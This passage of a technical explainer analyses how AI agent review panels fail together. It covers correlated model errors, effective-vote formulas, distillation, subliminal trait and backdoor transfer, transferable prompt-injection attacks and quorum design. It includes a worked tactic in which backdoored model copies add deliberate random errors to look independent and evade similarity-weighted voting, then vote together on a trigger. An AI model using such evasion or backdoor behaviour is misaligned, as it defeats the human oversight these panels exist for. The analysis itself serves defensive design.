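About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting among versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that they had tested only one problem.

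In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems and 23 models, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

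Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures per million inputs. An operator who had picked OpenAI's Codex would have gained nothing from voting, because none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test ever failed.

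### The effective number of votes

Joint failures show that a panel's votes overlap, but a designer also needs to know how many independent votes the panel is equivalent to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates this number with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys.

Give each agent a score of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The correlation between two agents' scores is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose there are k agents, each agent's score has variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is φ. The variance of the panel's average score is then

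(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For n independent agents, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, so

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more models would hardly help. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6. Five models with this correlation provide 1.95 effective votes, and a hundred would provide 2.52. This limit assumes that each new model is as correlated with the rest as the existing ones, so a human reviewer or a very different kind of system could raise it.

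At a correlation of 0.391, the four agents on the access-rights panel would provide 1.84 effective votes. This figure measures how noisy the panel's average is and does not directly give the chance of a wrong decision.

If each of the four agents wrongly endorses 10% of the requests it should reject, and their errors are independent, at least three will endorse the same bad request 0.37% of the time. With an average correlation of 0.391 between pairs of agents, the rate is about 5.3%, or 14 times as high, under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated votes. Another model could give a different figure, because the average correlation between pairs does not determine how often three agents err together.

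### Nine models on ambiguous questions

Kohli's nine models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main tests, MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each test had 1,000 items. 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

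Kohli estimated what independent voting would achieve by recording how often each model confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard items, then simulating each model's vote separately at those rates. In RewardBench, the fourth test in the table, the task is to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and each item has a fixed right answer.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single model | Simulated independent votes |
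|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three main tests, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models all chose the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters who all agreed. The majority was still right more often when the models all agreed (90.9%) than when they disagreed (63.1%).

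Many of these items are ambiguous. Of the 51 that every model got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half the people chose the most common label. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the panel. It is therefore harsh to call these verdicts errors, and using different providers would not make the questions clearer.

Ambiguity explains only part of the loss. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the human answers to each item. These panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Because the draws were independent, the items must have caused the whole drop from ten, and the models lost considerably more. The low count on RewardBench also suggests that the problem extends beyond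 questions with disputed answers.

The simulation of independent votes is less certain because it treats all items in the same third by difficulty as equally hard, so it counts some differences in difficulty as correlation between models. With ten levels of difficulty instead of three, difficulty explained 13% to 34% of the gap, depending on the test.

### Different models or different companies

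Kohli's panel included two pairs of models from the same company: GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick with Llama 4 Scout. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.436 for these pairs and 0.389 for pairs from different companies. By the formula, two models from one company are worth 1.39 votes and two from different companies are worth 1.44. The difference in correlation was larger on RewardBench, at 0.109, but both comparisons rest on only two same-company pairs.

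The choice of models mattered more than whether they came from the same company. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.161. When Kohli kept the best model from each company, the resulting group of seven had 1.93 effective votes, less than the average of 2.09 across all groups of seven.

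Using different agent systems had a similarly small effect for the coding agents. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time when the same system wrote both, and 55% of the time when different systems did.

Kohli did not pair any model with a copy of itself, but a panel with a single provider would often use copies. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared copies with mixtures of models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and groups of three or five programs voted on each test. Groups of five from one model achieved 24% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have brought, while groups that included at least two models achieved 44%.

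Across all groups of five, voting raised the share of fully correct results by only three percentage points, from 88% to 91%. The one-model groups ended up more reliable than the mixed ones, at 94% compared with 91%, but only because they started with better programs. Some of the mixed groups used different models from a single company. Together with Kohli's figures, these results suggest that replacing copies of one model with different models brings most of the benefit, and that using models from different companies adds a little more.

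*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even models that erred independently would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

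Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the models' accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the second leaderboard, where the models' designs were public.

On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. On the second, the increase was 5 percentage points. This is a concern for a panel made up of each company's best model.

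Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. A difference in measures may explain the conflict, since Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. When both models are very accurate, these questions are likely to have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key was wrong, both models may have been right.

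Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different companies fail together partly because they share training data and methods, but these correlations alone cannot separate the causes.

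Shared errors also affect protocols in which one model scores another's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company. A wrong answer was marked correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

### Whether a mixed panel beats its best member

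A mixed panel could be worthwhile despite correlated errors if it did better than its best member. Kohli's panel did so only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On the other three tests, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 92% of the groups of three included a program that never failed, so voting could not improve on their best member. In at least nine of the other groups, voting eliminated all failures even though every program was faulty.

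More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried giving more accurate models more weight, and tried Dawid–Skene, which estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations between models closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. If every model gives the same wrong answer, no set of weights can recover the right one.

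The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair, because an operator needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best. An operator without such questions might choose a bad model, and a panel protects against that. The worst of Ron and colleagues' programs failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. Kohli also cites work by Verga and colleagues (2024), in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets.

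An operator who has questions with known answers can also use them to choose the panel. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, while removing Llama 4 Scout lowered it by 0.1. On its own, Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but its errors overlapped less with the other models' errors. Most of the changes from removing a model were too small to distinguish from noise, so choosing a panel this way takes a lot of data.

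Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 to 300 items, but the models were wrong on roughly a third of them. If agents on an access-rights panel each err on 5% of requests, an operator would need about 1,300 past requests to observe as many errors per agent as Kohli observed per model on 200 items. Past requests may also contain few deliberate attacks, and agents whose ordinary errors differ could still all be misled by the same planted text.

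### Questions without a right answer

The best evidence for mixing models comes from work on policy questions that aimed to preserve disagreement. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, had agents argue for three options in a debate. Seven other agents then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each had instructions to judge from a particular point of view, such as security or practicality. In some runs every agent used the same model, Mistral-7B, and in others the seven used different small models from five organizations.

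Sela measured how concentrated the agents' first choices were, on a scale where 100% means all seven chose the same option. With different models, concentration fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on a child welfare question and from 46.0% to 22.9% on a housing question. These percentages are not shares of the vote. Based on the values Sela lists for each split, the largest group of agreeing agents shrank from about 5.6 to 4.5 of the seven on child welfare, and from about 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

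The decision changed only on the housing question. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model. With several models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and the other 5 were ties. On child welfare, the same option won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of 35 with several.

More disagreement does not necessarily mean better judgment. Sela chose the models in the mixed group partly for how well they suited their roles, while Mistral-7B played every role in the other group. Mistral-7B was also the only baseline, and another model might have produced more varied votes. Some of the new disagreement came from agents that drifted from their assigned point of view.

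When Sela gave more weight to agents that reasoned consistently from their roles, concentration fell further on child welfare, to 40.8%. On housing it rose to 26.6%, though not significantly in statistical terms, and the most consistent agents happened to favour the same option. A panel that weights votes by quality can therefore lose some of the variety it gained by mixing models.

Model groups may also start from a narrow range of views. *Can LLMs deliberate?* ran 1,980 deliberations among five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents scored 6.5 on its measure of perspective diversity, while groups of people scored 18.8.

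### Personas in place of providers

Giving copies of one model different personas would be cheaper and simpler than buying access to several companies' models. Doske (2026), in *Emergent Collaborative Deliberation in Multi-Model AI Systems*, claims that an agent's persona, not the underlying model, determines how the agent reasons. Doske's Consilium Protocol assigns personas to models and treats their disagreements as useful information. In 1,478 sessions on 32 topics, free models costing $0.0002 per batch reportedly produced analysis comparable to that of leading models costing $10.69.

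The results in Doske's single-author preprint do not establish that personas make errors independent. Doske reports how often agents challenged claims, but an agent told to be sceptical will probably challenge more claims whichever model it runs, and the challenges could still miss the same faults. Doske also reports that results varied little when the system reassigned personas to models at random. This does not show that individual models behave alike, because their differences may cancel out in the group average.

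The system found evidence for all 239 claims it checked, so the check does little to separate true claims from false ones. Another of Doske's findings counts against the main claim. Across the sessions, models challenged statements that AI is dangerous 11.6 percentage points more often than statements that its risks are overstated. Doske attributes this bias to the models' training, and if that is right, the personas did not remove it.

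In other experiments, changing the prompt did much less than changing the model. Nogueira and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. Mixing prompts raised the share of the possible gain from 42% to 44% in groups of five, while mixing models raised it from 24% to 44%. In Kohli's study, rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli did not test personas, but Sela's one-model group had different roles, and its votes were still much more concentrated than the mixed group's.

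Personas can make agents' opinions more varied, but contact between agents may undo much of this. In *More Is Not More* (2026), adding personas raised a measure of opinion diversity by 82% when each persona developed its own view over several turns, but by only 15% in a multi-agent setting, where the same personas' opinions converged on a shared account. This is another reason to collect votes before any discussion.

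More varied reviews are not always more accurate, either. *MARS* (2025) had several reviewers assess one agent's answer, and gave some cautious personas and others aggressive ones. This improved accuracy on only one test, and only marginally. Aggressive reviewers often criticized right answers, which could lead the agent that combined the reviews to change them. On an access-rights panel, a persona told to find faults might likewise block more requests without identifying the dangerous ones any better.

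## Why agents from different providers can still fail together

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes if one was built from another or if they were trained on similar data. Their agents may also fail together because they read the same poisoned document or depend on the same network. Adding a second provider helps with some of these causes much more than others.

### Models built from other models

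Models from different providers can share an origin. In January 2025, DeepSeek released smaller versions of its R1 model, which it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. A panel that combined one of the Qwen-based versions with an ordinary Qwen model could have two providers whose models started from the same weights.

R1's answers were the training data for *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

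Most of these exchanges targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use. But Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide a signal for training another model. This use is the most relevant to a review panel, because a model trained on Claude's grades may learn to accept and reject the same things as Claude.

In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distilling its models through another 28.8 million interactions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*, and Alibaba denied wrongdoing. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of the campaign to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports a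 later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their newest models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, but notes that no public technical evidence supports the claim and that similar outputs alone would not prove it.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they have not published the account records behind their claims. The number of exchanges measures how much text someone collected, not how much that text shaped the finished model. So a panel's designer can't tell from public information whether a Kimi model from Moonshot is independent of Claude or GPT.

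### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can copy its teacher's visible mistakes, but it may also pick up traits that aren't obvious in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When the student started from the same base model as the teacher, it often came to prefer owls too.

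Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights. They also gave a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student that started with the same weights in the direction the teacher had moved.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later repeated the number experiment on small research models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found weaker transfer between different models. For each animal, they measured how likely the student was to name it and compared this with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student exceeded every control and, when it did, how much its probability of naming the animal had typically risen.

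| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the weakest of these effects is real, because chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of runs above every control. A rise of one or two points is unlikely to affect a panel much, but a rise of 35 points could. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference in size. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model, so it fits another model's outputs less well.

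Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter on top, because they found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trace part of that result to the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

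Inherited traits can also be hard to find because they may depend on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's input). In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when its system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. An operator who tested an agent under one prompt and used it under another could miss such a trait.

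*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack and a *backdoor* can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless animal preferences. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The transfer was sensitive to the exact set-up, so the result shows that it can happen but not that it is common.

Distillation between companies usually involves ordinary text, which can carry a trait more easily than numbers can. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests, and filters remove any answer that refers to the thing it prefers. Feng and colleagues write that these traits crossed between different base models, and that later researchers found faint traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify. Different starting weights may therefore protect less against distillation than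 the experiments with numbers suggest.

### Similar training without a common ancestor

Models can also grow alike because their makers use similar data and methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this by measuring how much models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

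κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

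This basic version counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues changed it to count them as disagreement, and to use the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice. They applied the revised version to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues also found.

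Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. But the comparison does not isolate shared training data as the cause. Excluding pairs from the same developer removes the effect of a company distilling its own models, but not of one company distilling another's. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

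*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests that had many good answers. The similarity between models is therefore not limited to multiple-choice tests, which could miss differences that appear in free text.

Similar models may also fail to catch one another's mistakes. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key, every grader gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

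### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can look for text that misleads models from several companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 attacks (about 3%) succeeded, and these often worked on other models too.

A low success rate is little comfort if attacks transfer. Suppose each of the four agents on the access-rights panel falls for 10% of attacks, and an attacker has found one that fools the first agent. The attacker needs two more endorsements from the other three. If those agents fail independently of the first, the chance is

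3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If each of them instead falls for half of the attacks that fool the first agent, the chance is

3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 50%

An attacker can improve these odds further if the panel uses models that anyone can buy access to. The attacker can try many texts on the same models in private and submit one that fools three. The overlap in ordinary errors then understates the danger, because the attacker has picked a text on which the models fail together.

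### Shared documents and shared hosting

Agents with nothing in common internally can still read the same false information. In the MADBench case of the planted bill, one shared file led all five agents to recommend payment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how a crafted document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. If several agents searched for the same thing, their memories could hold the same false entry.

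An operator can reduce this risk by giving agents the access policy from a protected store and having them check the requester's history in separate systems. But every agent on the panel still has to read the request, so whoever writes it can address them all at once.

Shared hosting mainly threatens liveness. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. If the four-agent panel loses two agents this way, it can't collect the three endorsements it needs to decide anything. Lowering the quorum to two until they return could let the panel certify two conflicting decisions.

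An operator may also reach every provider through one cloud platform or reseller. Anyone who took control of that intermediary could change all the agents' answers in transit, which would threaten safety as well.

### What a second provider changes

Whether provider diversity helps depends on where the shared cause lies:

| Cause of joint failure | Effect of using different providers |
|---|---|
| One company's outage, or a bad update to its model | Removed, unless another provider's service depends on that company |
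| Identical weights | Removed, unless one provider's model is a copy of another's |
| Traits inherited through distillation | Weakened, but still possible through ordinary text |
| Similar training data and methods | Weakened slightly, and perhaps less for the most capable models |
| Attacks on the models | Weakened against attacks tuned to one model, less so against those that transfer |
| A poisoned document or a misleading request | The shared text remains, though some models may resist it |
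| A common cloud, network or reseller | Left in place unless the operator also separates the hosting |

A shared prompt is one cause of joint failure that using different providers does not remove. If the operator writes one set of instructions with a gap in the access policy, agents from four companies will all receive the same flawed instructions.

### Why good records do not rule out joint failure

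An operator might try to avoid these problems by trusting only agents with good records. Suppose five agents have each judged 1,000 past requests and been right on 99% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong on the same request is about

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that the five agents are copies of one model with a backdoor, and that none of the past requests contained the trigger. Each still has a record of 99%, but when the trigger appears, all five are wrong. Their individual scores look the same in both cases.

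If a trigger occurred by chance in one request in 300, a run of 1,000 requests would include it about 96% of the time. A run of that length without a failure therefore suggests that the trigger is rare in ordinary requests, but it doesn't show how the agents would behave when an attacker adds the trigger on purpose.

Weighting votes by reputation can make this problem worse. In a group of five copies that are each right 99% of the time and two agents from other companies that are each right 95% of the time, equal voting gives the copies 5/7 of the vote, or 71%. The standard weight for independent voters is the logarithm of the odds that they are right, which is ln(99) = 4.6 for each copy and ln(19) = 2.9 for each of the other agents. These weights raise the copies' share to 80% and reduce the influence of the two agents that might not react to the trigger.

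An operator can learn more from records of individual cases than from overall scores. If the five agents were all wrong on the same ten requests, they are probably closely related. But related agents can also err on different requests, because their prompts differ or their outputs are partly random.

### Discounting votes for similarity

If five agents always make the same errors, it is reasonable to give each one-fifth of a vote. The difficulty is in choosing what to compare. *Coordination is Self-Defeating* (2026), a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, proposes this weight for the computers that vote on a blockchain:

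weight = 1 − (correlation between the voter's recent outputs and the group's median output)

The post claims to prove that attackers who coordinate lose all their voting power, but the proof assumes that coordinating makes them resemble the whole group. A minority of attackers can resemble one another without resembling the group. Honest voters who agree on the right answer do resemble the group closely, so they lose voting weight.

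For example, suppose three honest voters each have a correlation of 0.95 with the median, and one attacker has a correlation of 0.2. The honest voters have a weight of 0.05 each, or 0.15 together, and the attacker has 0.8, which is 84% of the total. The proposal also excludes values too far from the weighted average, but the attacker now controls that average. If the honest voters report 20 and the attacker reports 30, the average is 28.4, so the rule would tend to exclude the honest voters.

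Comparing only the voters' errors avoids penalizing those who agree because they are right. An attacker can still make copies look different by having each of them give a few wrong answers on purpose. Suppose five copies share all their errors and are wrong on 1% of ordinary requests. Each then reverses its vote on a random 2% of requests, chosen separately from the others. The correlation between any two copies' errors falls from 1 to 0.32, and their accuracy drops only from 99% to 97%. By the formula for effective votes, the five copies now count as

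5 / (1 + 4 × 0.32) = 2.2 votes

instead of one. Their correlation is even lower than the 0.391 average for Kohli's panel, though that panel had harder questions. When the trigger appears, the copies stop the random reversals and all vote the same way.

*Coordination is Self-Defeating* concedes that voters with independent histories keep their weight the first time they attack together. It argues that attackers usually leave signs beforehand, and gives a 63% chance of detecting them after 1,000 recorded events and 99.3% after 5,000. Both figures come from a formula that the post neither derives nor tests against attackers who hide their preparations.

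An operator could instead give all the agents built on one base model a single shared vote. A false claim about an agent's base model would get around this rule, though random errors would not, so the rule depends on proof of which model is running. It also gives a weak model as much weight as five copies of a strong one.

Whichever weights the operator uses, it can give every agent on the panel the same test attacks and record how many agents each attack fools. This measures joint failure directly, but only for attacks the operator thought to include.

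## The honest quorum problem: valid votes for an invalid decision

The number of agents that a bad request can fool also determines how large the quorum has to be. *The Honest Quorum Problem*, by He and Yu, works out this relationship, beginning with the access-rights case. Every agent proves its identity, replies in time and signs a single vote, so the voting protocol works correctly. But the quorum still endorses the bad request, and the account gains write access to a part of the live system that it should never reach.

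### Wrong judgments that break no rule

An *epistemic fault* is a wrong judgment by an agent that follows the voting protocol. The agent may endorse an invalid request, reject a valid one, or abstain when the group needs its endorsement. A request is invalid if carrying it out would violate the operator's requirements, even if no program can easily check this.

The damage depends on whether the mistakes coincide. If six agents out of ten wrongly endorse the same request, they may certify it. If the six err on different requests, no bad request gets through, but good ones may fail for lack of support. He and Yu therefore use two budgets:

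- *e* is the most honest endorsements that an invalid request should attract.
- *u* is the most honest support that a valid request may lose, because agents reject it, abstain, reply too late or return an answer that the counting program can't match with the others.

Each budget has a confidence level. If e = 3 at 95% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that more than three honest agents will endorse an invalid request. Byzantine agents don't count towards either budget, because f already covers them. Telling agents to be more cautious will usually lower e and raise u.

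### Three limits on the quorum

The quorum size q has to meet three conditions:

1. *Invalid requests fail.* An invalid request can collect at most f Byzantine endorsements and e honest ones, so q > f + e.
2. *No two certificates conflict.* Any two quorums must share more than f agents, as in classical protocols, so q > (N + f)/2.
3. *Valid requests pass.* All f Byzantine agents may stay silent and u honest ones may fail to endorse, so q ≤ N − f − u.

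The second condition contains neither e nor u. A mistaken agent still signs only one vote, so it can't help certify two conflicting decisions.

Take a panel with N = 10, f = 1 and u = 2. The second condition requires q to be at least 6, and the third allows at most 7. Whether either value works depends on e:

| e | First condition | Values of q that meet all three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | q > 4 | 6 or 7 |
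| 5 | q > 6 | 7 |
| 6 | q > 7 | None |

With e = 6, a quorum of seven could certify an invalid request, while requiring eight endorsements could block a valid one. With q = 7, any four agents can block a request by withholding their endorsements, which gives them a form of minority veto.

The four-agent access-rights panel, with f = 1 and q = 3, meets the conditions only if e is at most 1 and u is 0. The panel can tolerate one honest agent endorsing a bad request, but if the Byzantine agent stays silent, one honest agent can block a good request by mistake. Any panel with the classical minimum of 3f + 1 agents and a quorum of 2f + 1 also requires u = 0, so one honest agent's mistake can block a good request whenever all f Byzantine agents stay silent.

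A simpler approach treats every mistaken agent as Byzantine and requires N ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. With f = 1 and e = 3, this takes 13 agents. With separate budgets and u = 2, eight agents and a quorum of five are enough, because the calculation doesn't guard against double voting by agents that are merely wrong.

### Why counting votes cannot guarantee a correct decision

All of this depends on knowing e, and no voting rule can remove that need. For example, the evidence for a request may include a note that the system's owner has approved it. That approval may still stand, or the owner may have withdrawn it an hour ago without the agents being able to see the change. The agents read the same documents and cast the same signed votes in both cases. A rule based only on the votes must therefore give the same result, so if it accepts the valid request, it also accepts the invalid one.

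He and Yu prove that a rule based only on who voted and how can't guarantee that the requests it approves are valid, even if it gives some agents more weight. The only exception is a rule that never approves anything. The proof is short because it puts no limit on how often honest agents err. A guarantee therefore needs further support, such as a program that checks validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest agents will endorse an invalid request. The proof doesn't show that votes are uninformative.

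The budget e is a limit of this kind, so a panel that relies on it is only as safe as the estimate used to set it. One of the other options, where available, may be better. In the example, looking up the owner's current approval would settle the matter, but adding more agents that read the same outdated note would not.

### The floor set by a shared cause

If a shared cause makes enough agents endorse an invalid request, the panel's failure rate can't be lower than the probability of that cause. Suppose seven copies of one model need five endorsements, and none of them is Byzantine. On 1% of invalid requests, a shared cause misleads all seven into endorsing. On the rest, each copy errs independently 10% of the time. The panel will certify 1.02% of invalid requests. With 70 copies and a quorum of 50, the figure is 1.00%, because the extra copies nearly eliminate panel failures from independent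 errors but don't reduce those from the shared cause.

Extra copies can't rescue a panel for which no quorum works, either. The first and third conditions together require

N > 2f + e + u

Each new copy raises N by one, but it also endorses the invalid requests that fool the other copies. This raises e by one too, so the panel gets no closer to meeting the condition.

A designer can do more by limiting how many agents share any one cause of failure. In the ten-agent panel with f = 1 and q = 7, up to five honest agents can have the same blind spot without certifying an invalid request, provided the others don't make the same mistake. The limit for outages is lower, because if the Byzantine agent stays silent, the panel can lose only two honest agents and still certify valid requests. Ten agents would therefore need at least five providers to survive an outage at any one of them. Lowering q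 to 6 reduces this to four providers, but then only four honest agents can safely share a blind spot.

### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Estimating how often two agents err together takes far less data than estimating how often seven do. But He and Yu point out that correlations between pairs do not determine how often many agents fail at once. For example, imagine two panels of four agents that each review 1,000 invalid requests and need three endorsements:

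| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fool exactly one agent | 0 | 80 (20 for each agent) |
| Requests that fool exactly two agents | 60 (10 for each pair) | 0 |
| Requests that fool all four agents | 0 | 10 |
| Total errors by each agent | 30 | 30 |
| Errors shared by each pair | 10 | 10 |
| Invalid requests certified | 0 | 10 |

Every agent in both panels has an error rate of 3%, and the correlation between any two agents is 0.31. The formula for effective votes gives 2.1 for both panels. Yet Panel A certifies no invalid requests, while Panel B certifies ten. An operator can tell the panels apart only by counting how many agents get each request wrong.

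### Calibrating a panel

He and Yu propose estimating both budgets from test cases before the panel handles real requests:

1. The operator defines the kinds of request the panel may judge, and records the policy, models, prompts, tools and document sources it will use.
2. The operator collects requests with a reliable label, valid or invalid. Labels can come from executable policy checks, formal verification or documented expert rulings.
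3. Every candidate panel judges every case. The operator counts the honest endorsements of each invalid request and the honest support that each valid request loses.
4. The operator takes cautious upper estimates of e and u, then chooses a panel and a quorum that meet the three conditions.
5. The operator signs a record of the result with an expiry date, typically 30 days later.

The panel may certify a request only if the record covers that kind of request and lists the agents' current versions. The operator must revoke the record early if a model, tool or document source changes, or if an audit finds that the panel certified an invalid request. Until the operator has recalibrated the panel on fresh cases, requests go to a person or need a quorum of N − f. The ten-agent panel would then need nine endorsements, so one Byzantine agent and one cautious honest agent could together block any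 request.

He and Yu also recommend continuously running a fixed set of test questions to catch unannounced model updates. This detects an update only if it changes the answers to those questions.

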